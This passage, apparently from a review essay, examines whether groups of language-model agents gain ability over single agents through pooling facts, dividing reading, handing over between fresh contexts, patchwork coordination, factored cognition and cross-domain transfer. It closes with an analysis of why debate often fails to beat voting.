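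A weaker model may not manage even this. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. The debaters scored 18%, against 1% for a vote over 30 separate attempts that used almost the same number of tokens. Both scores were below the 25% expected from guessing, although the debate's lead over the vote counts as a win for interaction by the logic of the ladder. A fake debate, in which agents received messages about unrelated questions, also scored 25%, and one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases, so the debate beat the vote without pooling much evidence.

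An agent can also miss facts because there is too much to read. He and colleagues built 128 questions whose answers were spread across several documents in a shared collection, and limited each agent to 12 actions. Agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and answered 20% of the questions. When a designer assigned three agents to read different documents and a fourth to combine their findings, the group answered 93%. Agents following instructions that the model wrote for itself answered 86%. The researchers had kept only questions that one agent with 12 actions usually failed, so these figures show how much dividing the reading can help, but not how often ordinary questions need it.

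### Agents that form their own organisation

In these experiments, a designer usually decided who would read what. He et al. also tested whether identical agents could decide this themselves. On HiddenBench, each of four agents could read one message or give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact and became a hub for the group.

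| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents | Accuracy minus pass@$n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers allowed | 49.6% | 20.3 | −30.0 points |
| Transfers allowed | 67.7% | 21.3 | −12.4 points |
| Transfers after a round of planning | 82.2% | 18.3 | +3.7 points |
| Hub chosen by the designer | 86.3% | 11.3 | +13.0 points |

The agents gained 18 points by organising themselves, but they used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, either negotiating transfers or waiting for the hub. The 3.7-point lead after planning could be due to chance, so no self-organised group clearly beat pass@$n$.

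The designed hub did so partly because it used a smaller budget. Its position against pass@$n$ was 25.4 points better than that of the group that only had transfers. Higher accuracy accounts for 18.7 of these points. The other 6.7 come from the smaller budget, which allowed fewer independent agents in the comparison and so lowered the pass@$n$ score the hub had to beat.

When the researchers prevented any agent from reading everything, the agents passed facts along in relays. These relays raised accuracy from 57% to 69%, well short of the 80% that a designed relay achieved. Given only the rules, the model could also write instructions for the same kind of hub before trying one. A group that followed them scored 88% and used less than half as many tokens as the self-organised group. That comparison is rough because it used only 56 of the tasks and a different batch of independent agents.

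So far, the evidence for spontaneous organisation comes from one model. The other three Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air formed no hubs, and gpt-oss-120b formed them in fewer than 5% of runs.

### Groups that train on their own checked output

He and colleagues then asked whether a group could improve its successors. Each agent wrote a first message before reading anyone else's. Without access to the task's right answer, a program checked that the message contained all the agent's private facts and took no side. Messages that passed became training data for the next generation.

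They tested each generation on 196 new hidden-profile tasks. The untrained 9B group was 25 points below pass@$n$. After one round of training it was 3 points below, and after two it was 16 points above. The 27B group started 1 point below and was 20 points above after one round and 28 above after two. Its second gain came from using fewer tokens rather than from better answers. A 4B group started 50 points below and finished 12 above.

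To check whether the second generation had built on the first, the researchers trained a comparison group in the same way on messages from the untrained model. At 9B, the second generation was 19 points better than the comparison group. When they repeated the training four more times, the average difference fell to 11.5 points, but the second generation was better every time.

The agents seem to have learned to share facts, not to make better decisions. In a related 9B experiment, a single agent with every fact scored 93% both before and after the first round of training, while the group improved by 18 points on tasks its members could solve when fully informed. This is a clear case of a purely collective gain. However, although the group taught itself to share facts, the researchers had picked out that habit. They already knew that groups do better when members state their facts before taking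 sides, and they chose what the program checked.

Three longer experiments with 9B agents produced four to six generations each:

- **Planning how to stack blocks.** Accuracy rose from 61% to 95%, with a simulator checking every plan. The first drafts of individual agents also improved, from 37% to 67%, and fewer calls ran out of tokens, so much of this gain is not collective.
- **Hidden-profile tasks.** Accuracy rose from 51% to 89%, and the group went from 15 points below pass@$n$ to 23 above while its cost fell from 14 agents to 8. In a parallel run, agents that trained only on their own solitary work stayed far behind. The accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers had used the same tasks to select each generation.
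- **Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards.** The score rose from 0 to about 4.5 out of 25. Agents that kept training on games from one fixed generation reached 2.9. The first generation lost fewer lives partly because it played fewer cards, and the last two gains were small enough to be noise.

Training gets harder when the group receives only one score for its joint work. In another experiment, agents built on 4B-parameter models searched software manuals for contradictions that the researchers had planted. Before training, 33% of the group's claims were right. Rewarding agents for their own success lowered this to 12%, and giving every agent the team's score lowered it to 15%, because an agent could add doubtful claims with little penalty.

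The researchers had more success with Shapley credit, a method from game theory that rewards each member for its average contribution across all the groups it could join. Members who report the same true contradiction share the credit, while a wrong claim counts against the member that made it. With this reward, 58% of the claims were right, and the group found more of the contradictions.

### Long jobs and the cost of handing over

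So far, groups have won by pooling facts or dividing up the reading. They might also win because a single agent performs worse as a job gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this case, which Tran and Kiela exclude by assuming that agents use their context perfectly.

If an agent works through a ledger one transaction at a time and keeps everything it has read in its context, it becomes more likely to make a mistake as the context grows. A fresh agent could take over with a short context, but it would have to rely on its predecessor's note, which may leave something out. Anchan and Sen call the accuracy lost to a long context the attention tax, and the accuracy lost at each change of agent the handoff tax.

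If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, they measure its cost as $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. The whole job succeeds only if every step does, so its success probability is a product, and the logarithm lets them add up costs instead. Let $a_t$ be the extra cost that the long context adds at step $t$, and let $h$ be the cost of one handoff. A chain that changes agents after every step beats a single agent over $L$ steps if

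$$\sum_{t=2}^{L} a_t > (L-1)\,h$$

In the worked example, each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context, each handoff note has 300 tokens, and the cost of a step rises by 0.000005 per token of context. A handoff costs 0.02. From the 12th transaction on, each step costs more for a single agent with a long context than for a chain that changes agents after every transaction. Because of its early handoffs, the chain's total cost doesn't fall below the single agent's until the 22nd transaction. Changing agents every four or five transactions would lower the total further by spreading the cost of each handoff over more steps.

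If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, every $a_t$ is zero or less and the single agent always does at least as well as the group, which matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion. The two sides of the debate had largely made different assumptions about how well a model uses a long context.

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The agent had to keep a running balance through ledgers in which some entries referred back to earlier ones only by number. As the context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, the single agent's error rate per step rose from 3% to 71%. The researchers took this curve from the single agent's own runs and measured the handoff cost on a separate set of ledgers. From the two they calculated how often a single agent, and a chain of agents with five transactions each, should complete a ledger without error. (They left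 percentage fees out of the scoring, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.)

| Transactions | Single agent: predicted | Single agent: observed | Chain: predicted | Chain: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Only the chain's results test the model, because the single agent's predictions come from the same runs they are compared with. The predictions for the chain are very close, but they are not quite forecasts, since the researchers chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete. The model also predicts that the chain takes the lead at about ten transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. No test used fewer than 20, so nobody has yet checked whether the single agent wins on short ledgers.

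On ledgers of 20 transactions, the chain also wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At 100 transactions the two wrote almost the same number, so the last row, 11% against 0%, is the fairest comparison.

The chain's advantage does not depend on having several agents. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent clearing its context every five transactions and continuing from its own note would be the same system, and they call the second agent "incidental". AI systems have completed a puzzle of a million steps using the same method of giving each step a fresh context.

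Fresh contexts don't help a model that fails at the individual steps. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that used a financial task with long price tables. When an expert divided up the work, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0% to 96.5%, but the weaker GPT-4o's rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%. Some of GPT-5's gain may have come from better tools, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists this result among those where the two sides of the comparison had different tools.

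### Why financial analysis gained and planning lost

The broadest experiment is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that studied voices inside reasoning models. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Every system had the same tools and prompts and a similar limit on computation. On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied enormously.

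On financial analysis, groups with a central coordinator reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, groups of independent agents reached 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative drop of 70.0%.

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read news and regulations, another could read company filings, and a third could study operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft task was to craft an object, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. In the groups, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and they used tokens to tell each other things that any of them could have seen directly.

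The 70% loss is weak evidence about voting, because Kim and colleagues joined the independent agents' outputs together without comparing them. But groups whose members communicated also did worse at planning, by 39% to 50%.

They also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups in which a coordinator checked the work. These figures estimate, from the record of each run, how much extra work the agents' failures created, not how many more wrong answers the groups gave. Across all six benchmarks, independent groups failed on 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53%. Groups with a coordinator failed on 54%. Central checking therefore made up for most of what the independent groups lost, but on average it did not put groups ahead of a single agent.

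Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their data include exceptions on both sides of this threshold. On office tasks, a single agent scored 63% and a group that debated scored 66%. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored only 34%, but a coordinated group scored 28%. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. How well a task divides into parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help than how hard the task is.

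### Ability or extra computation?

Interaction adds ability when a message gives a model information it could not have obtained within its own limits, such as a private fact, the contents of a document it had no time to open, or a summary of one part of a divisible job. In the best experiments, groths that exchange such messages do better than any selection from their members' separate answers could. But on HiddenBench, one agent with every fact did as well as a group that had to pool them, so the exchange seems to expand the information available to the members rather than the kinds of problem they can solve.

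If all members see the same material and can easily take it in, a group's advantage over one agent is usually just extra computation. The choice is then between many short attempts and one long one, and Anchan and Sen show that the better option depends on how often copies of a model fail together. If nearly every copy gives the same wrong answer on 1% of questions, adding more votes won't bring the error rate below 1%. One long attempt will eventually do better only if its error rate can fall below that level.

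The Navier–Stokes search has features of both cases. OpenAI's agents could all read the same material at the start, but after hours of work, each had results that the others lacked. A message announcing a new lemma adds no information under Tran and Kiela's inequality, since every agent could in principle have derived the lemma, but it could still have saved thousands of agents from repeating the same work. A comparison with 10,000 agents that don't exchange messages would measure that saving, but estimating pass@10,000 would take more than one run, and each run would cost about as much as the original search.

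## Can coordination alone carry ability into a new domain?

In most of these experiments, the members already knew how to do the task and lacked only facts, time or a short enough context. General intelligence also covers kinds of tasks that are new to everyone in the group. A group may succeed at such a task, but whether this is evidence of generality depends on how it succeeds.

### Three ways to succeed at an unfamiliar task

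Suppose a hospital asks a group of AI agents to manage its stock of platelets, a blood component that keeps for only about a week. One agent forecasts supermarket sales, another reads medical records, and a third plans deliveries, but none has dealt with blood.

If the hospital only wants a forecast of next week's demand, routing is enough. The group gives the past figures to the forecaster, which treats them like any other sales figures.

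If the forecast has to allow for planned operations, the group can recombine its agents' skills. The record reader counts the operations, the forecaster turns the count into expected demand, and the planner books deliveries to match. Each agent does a kind of step it has done before.

Neither approach works if one of the steps is new to everyone, such as deciding how many platelets to keep when a shortage could kill someone and any surplus is thrown away. The forecaster may have learned from selling fresh milk how to weigh waste against empty shelves. If it then masters the platelet job after 20 days of results, while an otherwise identical agent with no experience of milk needs 100, it has transferred something from one domain to another.

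| | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| **Routing** | One member does just as well alone, and the group fails if that member leaves |
| **Recombination** | No member succeeds alone, but each performs its own step at its usual level |
| **Transfer** | The group does better, or learns faster, than an identical group without the earlier experience |

A single success can't show transfer, because transfer is a difference between two histories. Let $S_B$ be the group's score in domain B after a fixed amount of practice there. The transfer from domain A is

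$$T_{A \to B} = S_B(\text{with experience of A}) - S_B(\text{without it})$$

Transfer from domain A to domain B can be negative if habits from A get in the way. It is zero if the group only routes tasks among fixed programs or recombines those programs, because nothing that happens in A changes how the group handles B.

A group can cover a very wide range of tasks without any transfer. Ten skills can form 720 different three-step chains, even if no chain repeats a skill, so the group could do many things for the first time without learning anything.

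### Services that develop new services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) makes the most ambitious case for coordination. He proposes that general intelligence could belong to a large collection of AI services, each performing a limited task such as translation, and calls this comprehensive AI services.

Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a region of that space. A program describes every task and every service as a list of numbers, then sends each task to the service whose list is most similar to the task's. Shopping sites already use this method to match customers to billions of products.

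Some tasks will fall into gaps between the tiles. For these, Drexler adds services that train new services on demand. A slower, more expensive layer behind them does AI research, trying out new designs, training methods and data. In his slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he concludes that "Automated service development is general intelligence."

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that coordination is enough. Matching tasks to tiles is routing, but the system can handle tasks in the gaps only because some of its services learn. Without those services, it could handle only the tasks that its existing tiles cover, alone or in combination.

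Drexler also describes the reuse of one service by many larger systems as a form of transfer learning. But if a warehouse robot uses a vision service trained for cars, and the service works unchanged, this is still routing under the definition above. He also mentions taking a network trained for a neighbouring task and training it further on the new one, which does qualify as transfer.

He expected many narrow services because subjects like organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them in parallel. He also found it hard to imagine one system that generalised across all human knowledge. That is much easier to imagine now that a single language model can write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry. This weakens his case for specialists but not his account of how services could add up to a general system.

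### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language-model agents. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. Part of their argument is that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that directs work to them.

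They give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone.

This is recombination, and it relies on agent A knowing what a financial report consists of. That is easy to find out, but when a task is new to everyone, somebody has to work out its parts. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents could break down or reframe a task that no member can do, but this may be the step that most needs general intelligence. If the orchestrator is a general-purpose language model, much of the patchwork's generality may come from the orchestrator. This fits their claim that a better orchestrator could quite suddenly turn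 an existing network into an AGI. However, they don't rule out a patchwork with no orchestrator, in which agents borrow or buy each other's skills.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a test for whether a patchwork AGI has arrived: the network should routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. They would watch for the best coalitions becoming able to solve harder tasks, new collaborations producing new abilities, and stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

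This criterion excludes pure routing. Ten thousand specialists and a perfect router might do everything a person can do, yet the network would fail the test because, for each task, some member could do it alone. Excluding routing is awkward because it is the first mechanism in their description of a patchwork. A network can also pass by chaining fixed skills in many domains, even if it can't learn anything. The criterion would be more convincing if it required success on kinds of tasks new to the whole network.

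Coordination alone may not explain the group's success. Agent B might manage the whole report if it had a document reader and could run code. The group's advantage would then come from how its designer distributed the tools. But unequal access is not always the explanation, since coordinated groups in the earlier financial analysis experiment beat single agents that had the same tools.

The hypothesis also assumed that single models were too uneven in ability, and too poor at sustaining long tasks, to be AGIs. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not finish software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. That premise is much weaker now. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs from 2026 that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws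 in the Linux kernel. Some 2026 results, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, did use many agents, but the agents in that search were copies of one capable model rather than a mix of narrow ones. General ability may therefore appear in a single model first. The economic argument still holds, because a business with access to a general model may still prefer a cheap specialist model for routine work.

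### Factored cognition

A patchwork divides work among members with different skills. Factored cognition is the more radical idea that members with no special skills, each seeing only a small piece of a problem, could together answer questions far beyond the ability of any one of them.

The scheme is recursive. A person receives a question and has a few minutes to deal with it. They can answer directly or write sub-questions for other people, who have the same choice. Answers then travel back up the tree until the first person can reply. If everyone above the bottom level asks $b$ sub-questions and there are $d$ levels below the top, the number of people involved is

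$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

With four sub-questions per person and five levels, this comes to 1,365 people. Nobody has to read more than a page, but the group could read several books.

Copies of an AI model could replace the people in the tree. Iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues, adds a training step in which a new model learns to produce the tree's answers directly. Copies of that model then become the workers in the next, more capable tree.

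People passing slips of paper could in principle run any computer program, because every program consists of steps that a person could carry out with a pencil. They could even train a neural network in a field none of them had heard of. In that sense, coordination alone can carry ability into any domain. But somebody would have to write a complete learning procedure into the rules for passing slips, and the work would take longer than anyone could wait. The practical question is whether people or models can find useful ways to split up a problem as they go.

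Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested one part of this with human participants. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Other participants each judged a single step without seeing the rest of the argument. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

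| What participants saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the method was somewhat informative. But these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under three other settings, accuracy with sub-claims ranged from 55% to 67%. The difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance.

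Part of the difficulty was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. The problem gets worse as trees grow if every step has to pass. Suppose each sound step has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly rejected. A true claim with four steps would then pass 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), but one with 20 steps would pass only 12% of the time.

The other difficulty was that short quotations left out context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the film's characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could see this, but the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a whole paragraph made it clear that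 the critic liked the film, but no single sentence did.

Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to help, and they might. AI systems have since completed very long tasks, such as the million-step puzzle mentioned earlier, by working in small steps. But the steps of that puzzle follow a known pattern, and even in Ought's experiment, the experts who divided up the arguments had read the entire review. In an unfamiliar domain, nobody yet knows how to divide the task or which details a colleague will need.

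### How economies enter new activities

Human institutions have often entered new domains, and economists have measured which ones they tend to enter. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, absorb it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on related knowledge the firm already has. For example, a paint manufacturer can read research on gene editing but will struggle to use it if nobody on the staff knows any biology.

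Later work found a similar pattern in whole economies. Researchers often infer that two products need similar knowledge if the same countries export both. Suppose that 20 countries are strong exporters of shirts, 25 of blouses, and 15 of both. The proximity of the two products is 15/25, or 0.6, because the standard measure divides by the larger group. For a country $c$ and a product $p$, the relatedness density is

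$$\omega_{cp} = \frac{\sum_{p'} M_{cp'}\,\phi_{pp'}}{\sum_{p'} \phi_{pp'}}$$

where $\phi_{pp'}$ is the proximity of products $p$ and $p'$, and $M_{cp'}$ is 1 if the country is already a strong exporter of $p'$ and 0 otherwise. The density is high if the country already exports most of the products that are close to $p$.

Hidalgo, Balland and colleagues (2018), in *The Principle of Relatedness*, report that countries and cities are between eight and twenty times more likely to enter activities related to what they already do than unrelated ones. This holds for countries exporting new products, cities patenting new technologies, and countries taking up new research fields. Countries depart from the pattern in only about 7% of cases.

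Researchers have not agreed on why this pattern exists, according to *Evaluating the Principle of Relatedness*, a working paper from Harvard's Growth Lab. The numbers could reflect transfer, with a shirt industry learning to make blouses. But they would look the same if experienced workers moved from one factory to another, which is closer to routing, or if both industries needed the same port.

Pinheiro, Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *The time and frequency of unrelated diversification*, used trade records going back to 1962 and found that countries entered unrelated activities more often as their economies became more sophisticated, up to a fairly high level of sophistication. They also cite studies of regions where firms and entrepreneurs from elsewhere tended to bring the unrelated activities with them. A region that enters a distant field this way has gained members who already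 know it, so its entry is little evidence of what its existing firms could learn.

### Transfer inside a single model

With AI models, researchers can measure transfer directly by training one copy of a model in domain A, leaving another untrained, and testing both in domain B. Many have done so since 2025, usually with mathematics as domain A because its answers are easy to check. They train the copy mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, or by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems itself and receives a reward for right answers.

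Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with strong results in mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains into other domains. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by both methods on the same mathematics problems:

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
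| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both helped the model with mathematics and science, but imitation made it worse at programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning raised its programming score by 11 points without any training in programming.

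Other experiments found much less transfer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the training raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. When the researchers trained a small model on one domain at a time, gains transferred between mathematics and programming, but not from either to law, finance or medicine. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports only marginal gains outside mathematics, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

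The starting model seems to explain part of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

They explain this with a simplified model in which an AI system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Let $\pi_0$ be the probabilities with which the system chose its strategies on a new task before training, $\mathcal{S}$ the strategies that training favours for tasks like it, and $\mathcal{M}$ the strategies that actually work. After training, the probability of choosing one that works is

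$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}$$

Suppose a system originally chooses trial and error 50% of the time, algebra 30% and case analysis 20%, and only algebra solves the new task. If training favours algebra and case analysis, the probability of choosing algebra doubles to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If training favours the other two strategies, that probability falls to zero. The same process can therefore produce either transfer or forgetting without the system learning a new strategy.

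Real training may also add new strategies. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that was missing from 16 earlier attempts at the same question. But an approach that the untrained model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of being missing from 16 attempts, so many of these approaches may have been rare rather than new.

The clearest case of transfer between different-looking domains comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They took a small language model and gave it further training on nothing but logic puzzles played on grids. They then tested it on very hard olympiad mathematics, using pass@32:

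| Stage of training | pass@32 in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 16% |
| After imitating solved puzzles | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| With an added reward for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The last two rows are alternative versions of the same step. After imitating puzzle solutions, the model began to check its work, guess and abandon failed approaches in mathematics too. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it calculate and check for longer, but guess and backtrack much less. Rewarding unusual solutions restored both habits. The puzzle solutions came from a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model's style of reasoning.

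Maniparambil and colleagues point out that the model had learned its mathematics from its original training text, and that the puzzles improved how it searched and checked rather than teaching it mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same dependence on earlier knowledge. Performance improved with training in other domains for mathematics, programming and science, which the original training text covers well, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

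Habits of reasoning also transfer unevenly. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model that learned by playing games against itself used case-by-case analysis about as often in mathematics (71%) as in the games (72%). It calculated expected values much less often in mathematics (28%) than in the games (78%), perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. But in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), models that learned from mathematics alone to use tools while reasoning improved by up to 14.5% on science, programming and knowledge tests.

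Whether training text includes explanations may matter more than its subject. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested the common belief that learning to program makes models better at reasoning in general. Training on pure code improved programming but traded off against performance on difficult mathematics. Text that mixed code or mathematics with explanations better accounted for the gains in reasoning.

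Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, where transfer is hard to isolate because developers train them on many domains at once. Still, the results show that a single model can carry skills into another domain. As in the evidence from economies, the new domain usually has to share something with what came before. For models, the shared element is a way of reasoning or knowledge from the original training text.

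### What the members of a group must bring

These findings matter for AI groups because most are made of such models. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is "often superficial". A developer typically takes one general model and tells one copy to act as a lawyer and another to act as a chemist. They say the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

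This is a judgement about the field rather than a measurement, but it fits the experiments on groups, where members of successful groups usually held different facts or read different documents. Telling one copy of a model to act as a "chemist" and another as a "lawyer" can change what each attends to, but both have the same training, so extra copies add attempts but not skills. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of identical models can achieve more than this, and whether future groups will specialise more deeply.

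Real specialisation can support learning without replacing it. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the relevant books. Other people's work gave him the time, but he still learned the physics and developed the theory himself.

For transfer to occur, something in the group has to change with experience, such as a member that learns, a service that trains new members, or a shared record that later work draws on. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model became better at mathematics by learning from a teacher model's feedback on its answers to programming and science questions. Members of a group could pass on abilities this way, but the teacher already had the ability, so the group gained a second capable member rather than a new domain. The groups that He and colleagues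 trained on their own checked messages did learn something new, but they used it on more tasks of the same kind.

The group also needs knowledge that the new domain can build on, and a member able to see the connection. Suppose the hospital's agents have fixed weights but keep shared notes, and one note says that demand for platelets drops before public holidays because surgeons postpone operations. If the hospital later asks them to manage its surgical supplies, an agent that reads the note may realise that demand for those will drop too. A fixed program that looked up the note only by the word "platelets" would miss this. The group would have transferred a lesson between domains without changing any member's weights, and the lesson would remain in the notes even if every agent were replaced.

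This would count as transfer by the group, and coordination would contribute to it. It would still depend on the note being true and on a member that can generalise from it. If demand had dropped for some other reason, the agents would carry the mistake into the new domain just as efficiently.

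## Can coordination alone correct a group's errors?

In their shared note, the hospital agents attributed a drop in platelet demand to surgeons who postpone operations before public holidays. Suppose the surgeons had postponed nothing, and demand fell because a ward closed for repairs. The agents could discuss the note, vote on it or bet on it. Each method removes some errors, but this kind can survive all three.

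### Discussion that changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, on average, a simple kind of discussion neither corrects errors nor spreads them. In their model, an agent's opinion works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers a question by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Its belief in the right answer is the share of balls of that answer's colour.

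Suppose the urn holds $S$ balls, a share $p$ of which are right, and the agent reads $n$ answers from agents whose average belief is also $p$. On average, $pn$ of those answers are right, so the expected new belief is

$$\frac{pS + pn}{S+n} = p$$

This quantity is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example.

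Take three agents that each start with six right balls and four wrong ones, and that all read all three answers:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 46% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 54% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 69% |

Weighted by probability, the new beliefs average exactly 60%, the same as before the discussion. A particular discussion can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but the rules do not move them towards it on average. A majority vote becomes slightly less accurate, falling from 64.8% before the discussion to 64.6% after it, because agents that have read the same answers are more likely to be wrong together.

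The theorem needs two main assumptions. Agents must respond only to how many peers give each answer, so an answer backed by a proof counts no more than a guess. Each agent's belief must also equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true if they are identical copies that all read each other. Real language models also read each other's reasons, so experiments are needed to find out whether they behave like urns.

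Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. These are the average scores when every agent read every other agent's answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate with both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. The paper also reports that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. On arithmetic, though, debate appears to have hurt the Qwen group. The vote was right 99% of the time before any debate, but the group was right only 67% of the time after five rounds. If all five agents had copied one agent chosen at random, they would have scored about 81%.

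There were exceptions. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84% on medical questions and the vote scored 82%.

The researchers then changed the rules so that any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. The Qwen group's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the plain vote's. But applying this rule requires knowing the right answer. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the majority, the best average was 76%, slightly below the plain vote's.

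### What tilts a discussion towards the truth

Discussion improves accuracy if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) that this happens when agents give more weight to more confident answers and those answers are right more often.

In the urn example, suppose a right answer adds two balls and a wrong one adds one. The expected belief rises from 60% to 64.4% in one round. If wrong answers add two balls and right ones add one, it falls to 55.5%. Confidence therefore helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and language models are often very sure of wrong answers.

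Zhu and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning to report their confidence accurately and to consider other agents' confidence. On GPQA, graduate-level science questions that were not used in the training, debate with Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 35.0% and 33.5%. On most of the other tests, debate led the vote by less than two points. The debaters also had extra training and wrote five rounds of answers, so some of the gain may be unrelated to confidence.

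They also tried starting the debate with more varied answers, sampling ten and picking the five that differed most from each other. For Qwen, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. But it doesn't help the group recognise the right answer. On the full set of general-knowledge questions, groups with varied starting answers scored about two points lower than a vote.

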